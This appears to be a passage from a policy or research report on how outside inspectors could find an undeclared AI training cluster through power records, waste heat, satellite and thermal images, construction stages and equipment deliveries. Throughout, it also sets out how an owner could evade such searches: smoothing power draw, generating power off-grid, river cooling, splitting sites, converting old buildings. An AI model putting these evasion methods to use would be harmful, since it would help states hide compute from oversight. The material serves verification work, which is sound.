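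Operators can already smooth out much of the variation in a cluster's power use. Choukse and colleagues built software that fills each pause in training with throwaway calculations and slows the training by less than 5%. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that a similar program eliminated the training pulses on a working cluster. Nvidia's GB200 systems can also hold each chip above a minimum power level. In a simulation with the minimum set at 90% of the chip's rated power, this raised energy use by 10.5%. Batteries waste less energy. *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026) cites a manufacturer's installation that cut the variation in power by 70%.

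None of these methods hides the site's average load, and filling the pauses raises that average while flattening the load. But smoothing removes the feature that best distinguishes a training cluster from a mine or a smelter. An owner could also put the cluster behind the same grid connection as either one.

An owner who generates all the power on site, without a grid connection, leaves nothing in the utility's records. Koopmanschap and Barten are right that this defeats grid monitoring, but their claim that it is relatively straightforward at any scale seems too strong for 200 MW, given the fuel that has to be delivered.

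In a closed state, the government controls the meters, the recorders at the connection points and the control rooms. Inspectors could ask for access under a treaty, but would have to check that the records were genuine. Without access, outsiders can measure only the grid's frequency, which they can do from any outlet on the same grid, or from a neighboring country if the two grids are synchronized. They might notice a 200 MW site failing suddenly on a grid the size of Ireland's, but probably not on one the size of the eastern American grid. They could not tell from the frequency alone that the load was a data center on either grid.

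## Waste heat and the cooling equipment that removes it

The electricity a site uses turns into heat, even if a state keeps that use out of every record. Currents warm the chips, the air moved by the fans loses its energy as heat when it slows, and only a negligible amount of energy leaves through the data cables. A site that draws 200 MW therefore has to release about 200 MW of heat for as long as it runs.

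The heat is of little use because it isn't very hot. Chips have to stay below about 90°C, and the water that cools them commonly leaves at 30 to 60°C. A perfect engine that took in heat at 45°C and released it to outside air at 20°C would turn only 8% of it into electricity (1 − 293/318, with temperatures in kelvin), and a real engine would convert much less. *Recasting AI Data Centers as Engines for Carbon Removal* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes using heat pumps to raise this low-grade heat to a useful temperature, but most operators release it outdoors.

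### Air, evaporation or a river

Most machines that release heat to the air are dry coolers or air-cooled chillers. A dry cooler is a radiator with fans, and it works only while the outside air is cooler than its water. An air-cooled chiller adds a refrigeration circuit, which can make water colder than the outside air but uses more electricity. Both need a lot of air. At four data centers around Phoenix, air left the cooling equipment 14 to 25°F (8 to 14°C) warmer than it entered, according to Arizona State University's *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026). If the air warms by 10°C, each kilogram carries away about 10 kilojoules, so a 200 MW site has to move about 20,000 kg of air a second, or 16,600 cubic meters.

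Evaporation carries far more heat per kilogram. In a cooling tower, warm water trickles down through moving air and part of it evaporates. Each kilogram that evaporates removes about 2.4 megajoules of heat, so releasing 200 MW this way evaporates 83 kg of water a second, or about 7,200 tonnes a day. The tower needs more water than that because the operator must regularly drain some to keep salts from building up. Cooling towers use less electricity than chillers, so a site with towers usually has a lower peak PUE.

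A river or the sea can absorb the heat directly. Warming water by 10°C takes 42 kilojoules per kilogram, so removing 200 MW needs a flow of about 4.8 cubic meters a second. This requires pumps, pipes and heat exchangers but no fans, and very little of the equipment is visible from above.

Fans and cooling towers are useful to a searcher because few buildings need so many. Koopmanschap and Barten find that this advantage disappears quickly as sites get smaller. A 10 MW AI facility fits in about 2,000 square meters, and a row of towers would look out of place beside such a small building. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A 1 MW facility usually uses an air-cooled chiller, which hospitals, hotels and supermarkets also have. A 100 kW facility fits in a 12-meter container and uses the same kind of air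 conditioner as 43% of commercial buildings.

Some of the largest AI sites use air-cooled chillers too, but they can be recognized by the number of machines. By Epoch AI's estimate, 121 chillers at Colossus 2 could support 200 MW, or about 1.65 MW each. The reference site would need roughly 90 to 120 chillers, more than any hotel has. But if the owner split the same computing capacity among 20 sites with Rubin chips, each site would need only two.

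### From fans to megawatts

Epoch AI estimates a site's power from its cooling equipment. An analyst first identifies the type of equipment, which requires satellite or aerial images with pixels of 30 centimeters or less. At Abilene the images show rows of rectangular units with 24 fans each, which Epoch recognized as air-cooled chillers. The analyst then counts the units and their fans, and measures the fans' diameter and each unit's floor space.

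To convert these measurements into cooling capacity, Epoch fitted curves to manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of products. It uses one curve for chillers and another for cooling towers. The last step is a division:

IT power = capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The cooling overhead is somewhat above 1 because the cooling equipment also removes heat from power supplies and lighting. A site's cooling capacity therefore lies between its IT power and its facility power.

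Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, shows how this works for cooling towers. An image of one building shows seven towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Epoch's curve gives the 14 fans a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 15 MW per fan. A permit document lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute. By industry convention, 3 gallons a minute make one cooling tower ton, which is 4,396 watts, so the permit implies:

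144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W = 211.7 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1%, but neither is a measurement of heat. The convention assumes that the towers cool the water by 10°F (5.6°C). If they cooled it by 8°C, the same flow would carry 305 MW. The Omaha comparison shows that an analyst with only an image can use Epoch's curve to estimate a tower's nominal rating from the size of its fans.

At the peak PUE of 1.2 that Epoch assumes for Google, 210.5 MW of cooling implies an IT power of 175 to 210 MW. The reference site needs 145 to 200 MW of cooling, which would take five to seven towers like those in Omaha.

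### How far the estimates can be wrong

Epoch AI's cooling estimates were almost exact in the two cases where it had a documented cooling capacity to compare them with. Where it had some other reference, such as IT power calculated from the number of chips, the estimates were between 77% and 118% of the reference value. The method's typical errors are probably larger than this range, because the largest error was bigger at first and Epoch then tuned the model partly on the same reference data. According to manufacturers' specifications, a machine's real capacity can be anywhere from half to twice the predicted figure, depending on its operating conditions.

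Epoch's wider margin for its IT power estimates in general, a factor of 1.4, is safer to use. With that margin, the true value for an estimate of 145 MW would be between about 105 and 205 MW in four cases out of five.

The worst errors come from misidentifying the equipment. When Epoch first analyzed Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW for a building much too small for that. Air-cooled condensers release heat without evaporating water, so each fan removes much less heat than a cooling tower's fan does. Epoch caught the mistake because the estimate was absurdly high, but a 50% overestimate at an unfamiliar site might have gone unnoticed.

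The method also fails where there are no fans to count, as at Amazon's standard data centers, and it would fail at a site cooled by river water. Epoch expects Amazon's design to become less practical as chips draw more power in less space, but an owner who wants to avoid attention could accept some inconvenience.

Even a correct estimate reflects installed cooling capacity, which can be more than the computers need. Operators keep spare units in case some fail, and they often install cooling before the chips arrive.

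### The claimed gigawatt at Colossus 2

On January 17, 2026, Elon Musk announced that xAI's Colossus 2 was operational and called it the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world". Two days later, Epoch AI replied that the site didn't have enough cooling to run its advertised 550,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips at full power, even in winter, when cold air makes cooling easier. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* put the cooling capacity at 350 MW. Epoch expected the site to reach a gigawatt in May.

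SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* counted 119 air-cooled chillers on August 22, 2025, and put them at roughly 200 MW. Epoch's count of 121, from September 8, gave a similar megawatt figure. Both estimates rely on similar product specifications, so they could share an error.

xAI seems not to have answered Epoch directly. Its side of the story appears in the S-1 filing of SpaceX, now its parent company, which is the document a company gives American regulators before it sells shares to the public. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* quotes the filing's figures and matches them to its images. The filing describes a first cluster of about 110,000 GB200 chips with 210 MW of "compute power", which Epoch takes to mean the power of the servers. Adding 14% for other equipment gives 239 MW of IT power. Epoch dates this cluster to October 2025 and the next, with 110,000 GB300 chips and 220 MW, to April 2026.

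If Epoch's dates are right, the site was running at no more than 250 MW when Musk made his announcement. Even the 350 MW of cooling was more than the computers were using, because some of it was for chips that came later.

Epoch's estimate for June 15 was 946 MW of IT power, based largely on the filing's figures for a further expansion. The cooling equipment alone implied about 850 MW, and the gas turbines about 900 MW. Cleanview estimated that the plant had 59 turbines totaling about 1.3 GW in mid-May. At a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4, 946 MW of IT power means 1.1 to 1.3 GW of facility power. So the site passed a gigawatt of facility power between April and mid-June, close to Epoch's forecast, but had not quite reached a gigawatt of IT power.

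This is the best public test of whether counting cooling equipment can expose a false claim, and the method did well. But the claim was an exaggeration, so the owner had no reason to hide the equipment, while an owner trying to make a site look smaller would have a strong reason to cover it.

### What thermal images can show

Thermal images could show whether cooling equipment is running. All surfaces emit infrared radiation, and warmer ones emit more. eoPortal's *Thermal imaging* lists two wavelength bands that sensors use, 3–5 and 8–14 micrometers, in which the atmosphere absorbs very little radiation.

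Because the atmosphere is so transparent in these bands, a sensor detects little of the warm air blowing out of the fans. It mainly records the surfaces the heat has warmed, such as coils, fan housings, roofs and nearby ground. A site can release 200 MW into the air while only a small part of its area appears hot. A cooling tower may be harder to detect than a dry cooler, because much of its heat leaves in water vapor and the tower itself can stay close to air temperature.

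Public satellites have coarse thermal sensors. *HeatMat* (2026) reports that the American Landsat satellites have pixels 100 meters wide, return every 16 days and are accurate to about 3°C. ECOSTRESS, an instrument on the International Space Station, has 70-meter pixels and returns every four days, according to *Partial recovery of meter-scale surface weather* (2026). NASA's MODIS sensors cover the whole world with even larger pixels, which researchers have refined to 500 meters. SatVu, a British company, sells images with 3.5-meter pixels. The table shows how many pixels of each kind would fit on a plot 300 meters square.

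| Sensor | Width of a thermal pixel | Pixels on the plot |
|---|---|---|
| MODIS (refined) | 500 m | less than 1 |
| Landsat | 100 m | 9 |
| ECOSTRESS | 70 m | 18 |
| SatVu | 3.5 m | about 7,300 |

If cooling equipment is 10°C warmer than its surroundings and fills a tenth of a Landsat pixel, the whole pixel reads only about 1°C warmer. Comparing neighboring pixels in one image is more reliable than the 3°C accuracy suggests, but a dark roof or a parking lot can easily produce a 1°C difference.

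In a thermal image with 3.5-meter resolution, an analyst can distinguish a row of chillers from the roof beside it. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) shows a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, and claims that such an image reveals which substation units and cooling machines are carrying a load. The type of heat doesn't distinguish a data center from a bitcoin mine of the same power, because both give off the same kind.

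SatVu overstated its service in January 2026 when it described it as continuous monitoring, around the clock and regardless of weather. The company had no working satellite in orbit at the time. ESA's *About HotSat-1* records that the first satellite worked only from June to December 2023, and WMO's *HOTSAT-2* gives the launch date of the second as March 30, 2026. The Rockdale image was therefore almost certainly more than two years old in January. SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) announced the first HotSat-2 images in May. They show refineries and a gas plant, which are much hotter than a data center. Each SatVu image covers only 16 square kilometers, so the service is suited to checking a known address.

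Drones can take thermal images from even closer. On March 9, 2026, SynMax, a company that sells data on energy projects, flew a thermal drone over a 50 MW data center building in Vineland, New Jersey, with a reported start-up date of October 2025. In SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* (2026), the rooftop cooling units are all installed and uniformly cold, and the company concludes that the building was not running. Cold weather wouldn't explain this, because 50 MW of heat has to leave through the coils in any season. A few servers could still have been on, and SynMax was advertising its flights, but the images are good evidence against a large load that day.

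### Tests of how much heat is visible

Most published tests of data center heat were prompted by concern for nearby residents, but they also indicate what a searcher could detect. The largest is *The data heat island effect* (Marinoni, Lio' and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not yet been peer-reviewed. It uses MODIS surface temperatures from 2004 to 2024 around 8,472 data centers outside dense cities, and compares the months after each one opened with the years before. The ground was 2.07°C warmer on average, with a range from 0.3 to 9.1°C, and the paper reports a rise of 1°C as far as 4.5 km away.

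Waste heat almost certainly did not cause this warming, so the warming is not evidence that satellites could find data centers almost anywhere by their heat. *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect* (Judge, 2026) notes that most of the data centers in the sample draw only around 10 to 20 MW and that concrete roofs and parking lots could produce the whole rise. By a rough calculation, 15 MW spread over a circle with a radius of 4.5 km comes to about 0.24 watts per square meter, around a thousandth of average sunlight, which is too little to warm the ground by anything close to 1°C.

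A smaller study by the Uruguayan news outlet Amenaza Roboto, published by the Pulitzer Center, separated the two causes at a 12 MW data center in Pando that belongs to the state telephone company, Antel. The journalists, advised by a biologist, used 32,861 Landsat readings from 25 years to compare the site before construction (2000–2013) with the site in operation (2017–2025). A nearby post office depot and textile warehouse served as controls. The site became 2.1°C warmer than its surroundings. About 0.2°C of this was a background trend. Replacing plants with buildings and pavement accounted for 83% of the rest, and the servers and their cooling for 17%, or 0.32°C.

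The ground around the warehouses got steadily cooler with distance, but the ground around the data center stayed about as warm as the building for the first 150 meters. The journalists attribute this to warm air from the cooling equipment. They put the odds of a chance result at less than one in a billion, which is too confident because many of the readings come from the same images. The comparison also rests on one data center and two warehouses, so some other peculiarity of the site could explain part of the difference.

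If the warming from servers grew in proportion to power, a 200 MW site would add about 5°C, which Landsat could easily detect. Nobody has tested that assumption, and a larger site also spreads its heat over more land. The Pando result shows that most of the warming at a small data center would also appear at any new warehouse, so a warm patch in a Landsat image is weak evidence of computing.

The Arizona State University study, published in a peer-reviewed journal, covers four sites of 36 to 169 MW, closer in size to the reference site. Between June and October 2025, the researchers drove cars with fast temperature sensors upwind and downwind of each site at the same time. The air downwind was 1.3 to 1.6°F (0.7 to 0.9°C) warmer on average and up to 4°F (2.2°C) warmer. The effect was detectable up to a third of a mile (about 500 meters) from the perimeter. Someone on a public road could therefore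 detect the heat of a 200 MW site, but only when the wind blew toward them and if they already had a reason to be there. Satellites could not repeat the measurement because they record ground temperature, which can differ a lot from air temperature.

### Weather, season and reused heat

Clouds block thermal images. *Urban Heat MiniCubes* (2026) notes that a cloudy pixel reads cooler than the ground below it, so overlooked thin cloud could make a running site seem idle. Sunshine can make an idle site seem to be running, because by midday an ordinary roof can be as hot as a chiller. Landsat passed over the Pando site at about 10:30 in the morning. HotSat-2 crosses the equator at noon and again around midnight. Night images should be more useful, since roofs and pavement have cooled by then and a data center keeps giving off heat.

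Season matters in a similar way. In winter, a warm machine stands out more against cold ground, but cold air removes heat more easily, so the operator can run fewer fans or slow them down. In summer, nearly all the equipment runs, but the surroundings are hot too. A series of images over a year would be much harder to misread than a single image.

An owner can also use the heat to warm nearby buildings, as a growing number of projects do (Spencer 2026, *Data Center Waste Heat Recovery*). *District heating utilizing waste heat of a data center* models heat pumps that deliver the heat at up to 120°C, hot enough for a town's heating pipes. Much of the heat then leaves the site through those pipes and escapes from houses across the town, where no one could trace it to a data center from a thermal image.

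Reusing heat on this scale would be hard to arrange for a secret site. A 200 MW data center would need tens of thousands of homes to take its heat, and homes need little heating in summer. The heat pumps would also add to the total electricity use. Unless the owner finds a customer that needs heat all year, the site still needs enough chillers or towers for its full load in July, which an analyst can count in any month.

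## Construction seen from satellites and the problem of searching a whole country

Satellites can record a data center site from the time bulldozers clear the land. An analyst can count its cooling units only after workers install them, usually late in construction. A large data center normally takes more than a year to build, so a searcher has many chances to photograph it before anyone can train a model there.

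### From cleared land to running fans

The Federation of American Scientists lists eight stages that an analyst can follow in satellite images: site clearing, planning of the data halls, foundations, steel frame, roof, cladding, installation of electrical and cooling equipment, and commissioning, when the site starts up. How much an analyst can recognize depends on the image's resolution, the width of ground that one pixel covers. The table is a rough guide based on advice from the Federation and Epoch AI.

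| Stage | What appears from above | Pixel size that usually suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Land clearing | Bare ground, fences, a perimeter road | 10 m |
| Foundations and steel frame | Dark membrane, pale concrete, thin metal members | 1 m |
| Roof | One large pale rectangle | 10 m |
| Substation | A gray lot with transformers, or a plain building with cables | 50 cm |
| Backup generators | Rows of long boxes without fans | 50 cm |
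| Cooling units | Large fans on towers, many small fans on chillers | 50 cm for towers, 30 cm for chillers |
| Operation | Water vapor, moving fans, parked cars | 30 cm |

Sentinel-2, a European satellite program, supplies free images of nearly all land about every five days, with 10-meter pixels. A data center with a footprint of 100,000 square meters fills about 1,000 of those pixels, so the cleared ground and the finished roof stand out. A cooling tower fan 5.5 meters across, like those at Google's site in Omaha, fills about a quarter of one pixel. In a commercial image with 30-centimeter pixels, the same fan is about 18 pixels wide.

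Companies such as Vantor and Airbus sell images this sharp for hundreds to several thousand dollars each. Epoch AI uses the free images to date land clearing and roofs, and buys sharp ones to identify equipment. Most stages last for months, so one clear image a month is enough to follow them. An image of the foundations can show how the owner plans to arrange the rows of racks, but it must be taken before the roof covers them.

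Cloud can hide a site in a rainy region for weeks. Radar satellites can image it through cloud and at night because they send out their own microwave pulses. Europe's Sentinel-1 program provides free radar images that resolve details of about 20 meters, which should be enough to notice a large new building but not the equipment beside it. The Federation of American Scientists lists radar among the sensors that researchers still have to assess for tracking data centers.

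Most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, according to the Federation's study. The large AI sites in Epoch's collection take from just over a year to about 3.6 years between the start of construction and operation, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that the largest take under two years, starting from empty land.

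The order of the stages can vary. One building at a campus in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, had all its chillers in place before it had a roof, according to Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026). Epoch AI expected the building to be running by the end of 2026, based on how long earlier buildings there took.

An owner can also skip the early stages of construction by converting an existing building, as xAI did when it put Colossus 1 into a disused factory. A search for cleared land would not have found the site. In July 2024 the Memphis utility published a map of the site's substations drawn over a satellite image from April 2023, which already showed the factory more than a year before anyone announced the project.

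### Company claims at Ajman and Memphis

The Federation's study applied these methods to two sites whose locations were already public. At Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, it followed the construction of a 100 MW data center by Khazna, a large Middle Eastern builder, from May 2024 to November 2025. It compared free images from Sentinel-2 and Google Earth with the company's announcements. At Colossus 1 in Memphis, it used an image from October 19, 2025, to show how to identify equipment at an operating site. Its author, a trained imagery analyst, had also worked on Epoch's collection, so the study is not an independent check on Epoch's methods.

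In May 2024, five months before Khazna announced anything, two fenced construction yards were visible at Ajman. A housing development was under way to the east, and the yards alone could not have shown that a data center was coming. On October 15, Khazna accurately announced that it had broken ground. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows the outline of the site and a dark line inside it. A sharper image a month later showed that the line was a road under construction.

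On April 21, 2025, Khazna reported that the "steel structures" were complete. But an image from April 3 shows unfinished foundations, with bare ground at the eastern end, and the steel did not look nearly complete until August. Khazna may have meant something narrower by the phrase, according to the study. Even so, 18 days is too short to finish the foundations of a building that size and put up its frame.

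Khazna's schedule also slipped. In October 2024, it promised a working site by the third quarter of 2025, but by April 2025 its date for the "initial project phase" was December 2026. That is 26 months after the groundbreaking, well within the normal range. Khazna was exaggerating its progress, as Musk did at Colossus 2. An analyst could date the stages of an undeclared site in the same way, but would have no announcements from the owner to compare with the images.

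At Colossus 1, the study identified three substations, 12 gas turbines, rows of backup generators, and both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers. The utility had published capacities of 8 MW and 150 MW for two of the substations. The third looked about as large as the 150 MW one, so the study inferred the same capacity, and a utility statement from May 2025 supports this. Without the published figure for the 150 MW substation, the third would have been much harder to size. Epoch's estimates for the whole site, based on cooling equipment, ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published capacity of 300 MW.

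The permit allowed 15 turbines, so the study concludes that xAI was complying. That may be true of Colossus 1, but one image of one site is weak evidence about the company, which soon faced the same dispute over its turbines for Colossus 2.

The study describes several limits of satellite images. A substation beside a data hall may serve a neighbor, the power plant may be miles away, and water-cooled chillers usually stand indoors. In hot, dry countries the substation may be indoors as well. The study deals mainly with sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, because smaller ones can fit inside ordinary buildings. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who research AI computing, argued in 2024 that images give little information about the number of chips, their type or their power use. The study agrees that chips can't be seen from above, but argues that images can support broad estimates of a site's capacity.

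### Confirming a site and finding one

In both case studies, the analyst knew where to look. The Federation of American Scientists considers ordinary satellite images "not well suited" to a search without a known location, because the buildings may be too generic to recognize. Scher and Thiergart think satellites could detect data centers under construction within a year of a serious effort. However, they doubt that analysts can use images to distinguish an AI data center from a conventional one, or that they can always distinguish it from a factory.

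A hint about the area makes the task much easier. After the *New York Times* reported on Amazon data centers in Mississippi, Epoch's researchers searched Madison County by eye in free images. They found a large patch of freshly cleared land with buildings on it, and recognized the design from an Amazon site they had already identified in Indiana. The owner of a hidden site would try to keep its location secret and avoid a recognizable design.

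Searching a whole country is a far larger job. China covers about 9.6 million square kilometers. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, so covering China once would cost at least $144 million at list prices, and much more for images sharp enough to show cooling fans. A government with its own satellites would not pay those prices, but it would still have to examine the images.

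It is cheaper to look for change in the free images first and buy sharp ones only where something has been built. Webinar slides from CPR (2026) describe this method for a county in North Carolina. A script divides the county into squares 6 km wide. For each square, it finds an image with little cloud within a 30-day window and retrieves another from 12 months earlier for comparison. Covering China would take about 267,000 of these squares.

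Software can also measure the change. Janosov, in *Quantifying Vegetation Loss Around the Largest U.S. Data Centers*, used Sentinel-2 images to calculate a vegetation index from near-infrared light (NIR), which leaves reflect strongly, and red light, which they absorb:

NDVI = (NIR − red) / (NIR + red)

The index runs from −1 to 1 and falls when builders clear the plants from a site. The start of construction was detectable in the record at 19 of the data centers. At 14, the index fell by at least 0.15, with a median fall of 0.35, and the loss stayed within the site's footprint. The locations of these sites were already known. A search for unknown sites using the index would also flag new warehouses, housing estates and roads, and would probably miss a data center built on desert or old industrial land.

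### How much Epoch has found

Epoch AI's estimate of its own coverage gives some idea of how much an open search can find. Epoch divides the total computing capacity of the sites in its collection by the total in its database of chip sales. For December 3, 2026, this share was 46%, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. 404 Media reported 15% when the collection opened in November 2025, and the figure had reached 44% by September 2026.

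The interval is too wide to tell whether the collection holds most of the capacity. At 46%, the sites outside the collection hold about 1.2 times as much capacity as those inside it. At 79% they hold about 0.3 times as much, and at 30% about 2.3 times.

The 46% measures how much researchers have documented, mostly at sites that nobody tried to hide, so the missing 54% is not the share that satellites fail to find. Epoch chooses which sites to study, concentrates on large and American ones, and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. The figure also depends on chip sales, so chips that a state made in secret and installed at a secret site would be missing from both sides of the comparison and would not change the percentage.

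### What images revealed about Huawei's site at Horinger

Epoch AI published a report in November 2026 on Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. Huawei had announced the project, and land clearing began on October 8, 2023, after an official ceremony, so Epoch AI was again confirming a known site.

*China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, an article in the Spanish technology magazine Xataka, summarizes the results. Epoch used the cooling units to estimate a capacity of 286 MW for four buildings, three of them already running. It inferred from Huawei's chip sales that the running buildings held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Together these are equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, or 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

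Epoch's power estimate of 286 MW falls between the figures for the site's substation (304 MW) and its backup generators (230 MW), which Epoch used as checks. These checks don't test the number of chips, which still depends on the sales estimate and on the assumption that Huawei filled the buildings with the chips it was selling at the time.

Epoch AI's method for deciding when each building began to run is the most useful part for a searcher. Building 1 was structurally complete by February 2025. In an image from June 11, 2025, some of its cooling tower fans had colored fringes. Satellites record each color at a slightly different moment, so a moving object can appear in a different place in each color. Epoch took the fringes as a sign that the fans were turning and the building was in use, 20 months after land clearing began.

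Building 4 was also nearly finished in February 2025, apart from several cooling towers. In March 2026 a crane still stood over it and no vapor was visible above the towers. Epoch did not judge it to be running until May 2026, when the fans had colored fringes and cars were parked in front. The building took about 15 months to go from a nearly complete shell to operation, so a shell alone is poor evidence that a site can compute. On average, the buildings at Horinger took about two years from the start of the shell to operation near full capacity.

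Epoch also used local paperwork. A government notice reported that Building 2 had passed a completion filing around September 23, 2026, and Epoch allowed three more months to install servers. For a building due in 2028, Epoch adjusted the planned number of chips by the reported share of racks in use in the area, about 76%. At the other Inner Mongolian site, in Ulanqab, Epoch estimated 221 MW of IT power and 123,000 H100-equivalents, but could say only that the chips "possibly" belong to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

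Horinger and the Ulanqab campus together hold about 204,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 7% of the roughly 2.8 million that ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China has access to, including chips it uses remotely in other countries. Separate methods based on chip supply and chip demand gave nearly the same total, though ChinaTalk claims confidence only to within an order of magnitude.

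Free online maps may be less reliable in China. *Design Studio*, a student project on the data centers at Zhangjiakou, found misaligned streets on Google's maps and blurred areas around some facilities. This is one project's observation. An analyst can avoid the problem by using Sentinel-2 or buying fresh images.

A harder problem is that many data centers are built in the same places. Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026) reports that Ulanqab alone had attracted 84 data center projects by the end of 2025. An undeclared data center there would look like any of the others. A list of the declared projects with their addresses would help to pick it out, but sharper images would not.

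### Clymer's image classifier

Nobody can examine hundreds of thousands of map squares by eye every year, so a national search would need software. The Federation of American Scientists describes automated detection of data centers as "primarily conceptual at present" and says that training a model to do it would take a large collection of images.

In 2025, Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, published a classifier that judges from satellite images whether a building is a data center. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size, at 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. One of the smallest was a university cluster. This fits their finding that cooling towers are economical only above 5 to 10 MW.

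The 10 MW threshold is imprecise because the sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the classifier could start to fail anywhere in that range. A perfect score also means less in a small sample. If a classifier finds 20 sites out of 20, its true detection rate could still be as low as 86% (at 95% confidence, since 0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). Finding 100 out of 100 would rule out a rate below 97%.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10 MW figure rests on a single analysis and that more effort might reveal smaller sites. They still say that satellites "reliably" detect sites above 10 MW, which seems too strong for a whole country. Searching a country is harder than recognizing a data center in an image of one, because the classifier must also reject nearly every other building. The reference site is far above 10 MW, but if its owner split it among 20 sites, each would be near or below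 that level.

### One hidden site among 100,000 buildings

Suppose that a country has 100,000 large industrial buildings and that one of them is an undeclared data center. A classifier never misses a data center, but it wrongly flags 1% of the other buildings. The number of false alarms is:

99,999 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000

The classifier flags about 1,001 buildings, so each has about a 0.1% chance of being the hidden site. The chance is so low because hidden data centers are a tiny share of all buildings (a low base rate). Even a test that correctly rules out 99% of ordinary buildings leaves inspectors with about a thousand places to visit.

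A second test of the flagged buildings, also with a 1% false-alarm rate, would cut the false alarms to about 10 and raise the chance that a remaining building is the hidden site to 1 in 11. The table also shows the results if each test catches a real data center only 90% of the time.

| Tests passed | False alarms left | Chance that a flagged building is the hidden site, if tests never miss | Chance that the hidden site is still on the list, if each test catches 90% |
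|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 90% |
| 2 | 10 | 9% | 81% |
| 3 | 0.1 | 91% | 73% |

Each extra test makes the list more trustworthy but could also remove the hidden site from it. With about ten buildings left, inspecting them all would probably be better than applying a third test from a distance. Baker and colleagues likewise expect satellite images to help most when combined with inspections of suspect sites.

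The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, meaning that an ordinary building that wrongly passes one is no more likely than others to pass the next. Independence is hard to achieve. Scher and Thiergart suggest thermal images for detecting working data centers, because chips that run constantly may keep the building within a narrow temperature range all day. But if 200 of the 1,000 false alarms were conventional data centers, nearly all of them would pass this test too. If 1% of the other 800 also passed, about 208 false alarms would remain instead of 10. A list of declared data centers would remove most of those 200, if inspectors had checked it. Electricity records, where inspectors can get them, would be a better second test than another image.

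Searchers can also reduce false alarms by checking only new buildings. If 3% of the 100,000 were new in a given year, a single test of those 3,000 would produce about 30 false alarms. Free Sentinel-2 images are good enough to show which buildings are new. But a search limited to new buildings would have missed the old factory in Memphis that became Colossus 1.

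## Deliveries of transformers, generators, cooling plant and chips

xAI did not have to clear land for Colossus 1, but it still had to bring in everything that went inside the old factory. Suppliers, haulage firms and customs officers handle such equipment months or years before a site draws power, and they all keep records. A searcher who doesn't know where a site is might still find out about the deliveries.

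The table is a bill of materials for the reference site. The electrical quantities are rough estimates based on the site's 200 MW of facility power and common unit sizes. Engineers rate transformers in megavolt-amperes (MVA), and a 200 MW load needs about 210 MVA of transformer capacity because part of the current does no useful work.

| Equipment | Quantity | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Large transformers | 3 of about 105 MVA | Two can carry the full load if one fails |
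| Smaller transformers | 85 or more of 2.5 MVA | They lower the voltage again near the servers |
| Switchgear (circuit breakers and switches) | At least one set per transformer | |
| Diesel generators | 67 to 80 of 2.5 to 3 MW | They can back up the whole site |
| Cooling | 90 to 120 chillers, or five to seven large towers | Units like those at Colossus 2 or Omaha |
| Servers | 12,500, with eight H100s each | |

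Nvidia's data sheet gives a weight of about 130 kg per server, so the 12,500 servers weigh about 1,600 tonnes without racks or packaging. That is about 65 full truckloads, or 15 flights by a large cargo plane. The same computing capacity on Rubin chips would fill 157 racks. If each rack weighs 1.5 to 2 tonnes, they would weigh 240 to 310 tonnes in total and fit on about a dozen trucks.

By Epoch AI's figures, the reference site would cost about $5.5 billion, of which about $1.7 billion is for the building, land and utility works and $3.8 billion is for servers and networks. The $3.8 billion works out to roughly $300,000 per server, including its share of the network. Epoch uses the same cost per watt for every type of chip, so the Rubin version, with 41 MW of IT power, would cost only about $1.6 billion.

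Smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, which would raise the cost of the reference site's computing equipment to $5.7–7.5 billion. Payments that large also leave traces, and two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include financial intelligence to find them.

### Large transformers

A transformer of about 100 MVA weighs on the order of 100 tonnes. Manufacturers build each one to order, and few factories can make the largest. Moving one takes a special trailer or rail car and often a survey of the bridges along the route. In 2024 and 2025, American buyers commonly waited two to four years for delivery. A new order for the reference site could therefore be placed before construction starts. A searcher with access to the manufacturers' order books would then detect the project earlier than satellite images could reveal it.

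If the transformer crosses a border, customs officers at both ends record its weight, value, seller and buyer. The importing state can keep its own records secret but has no control over the exporter's. Public trade statistics are much less useful than the individual declarations, because the standard customs category covers every oil-filled transformer above 10 MVA. Three units for a data center would be hard to distinguish from those for wind farms, steelworks and ordinary substations. A delivery is suspicious only if it doesn't match any known project, so the searcher needs a good list of projects. A data center built on an old industrial site may need few new transformers, because the site may already have some.

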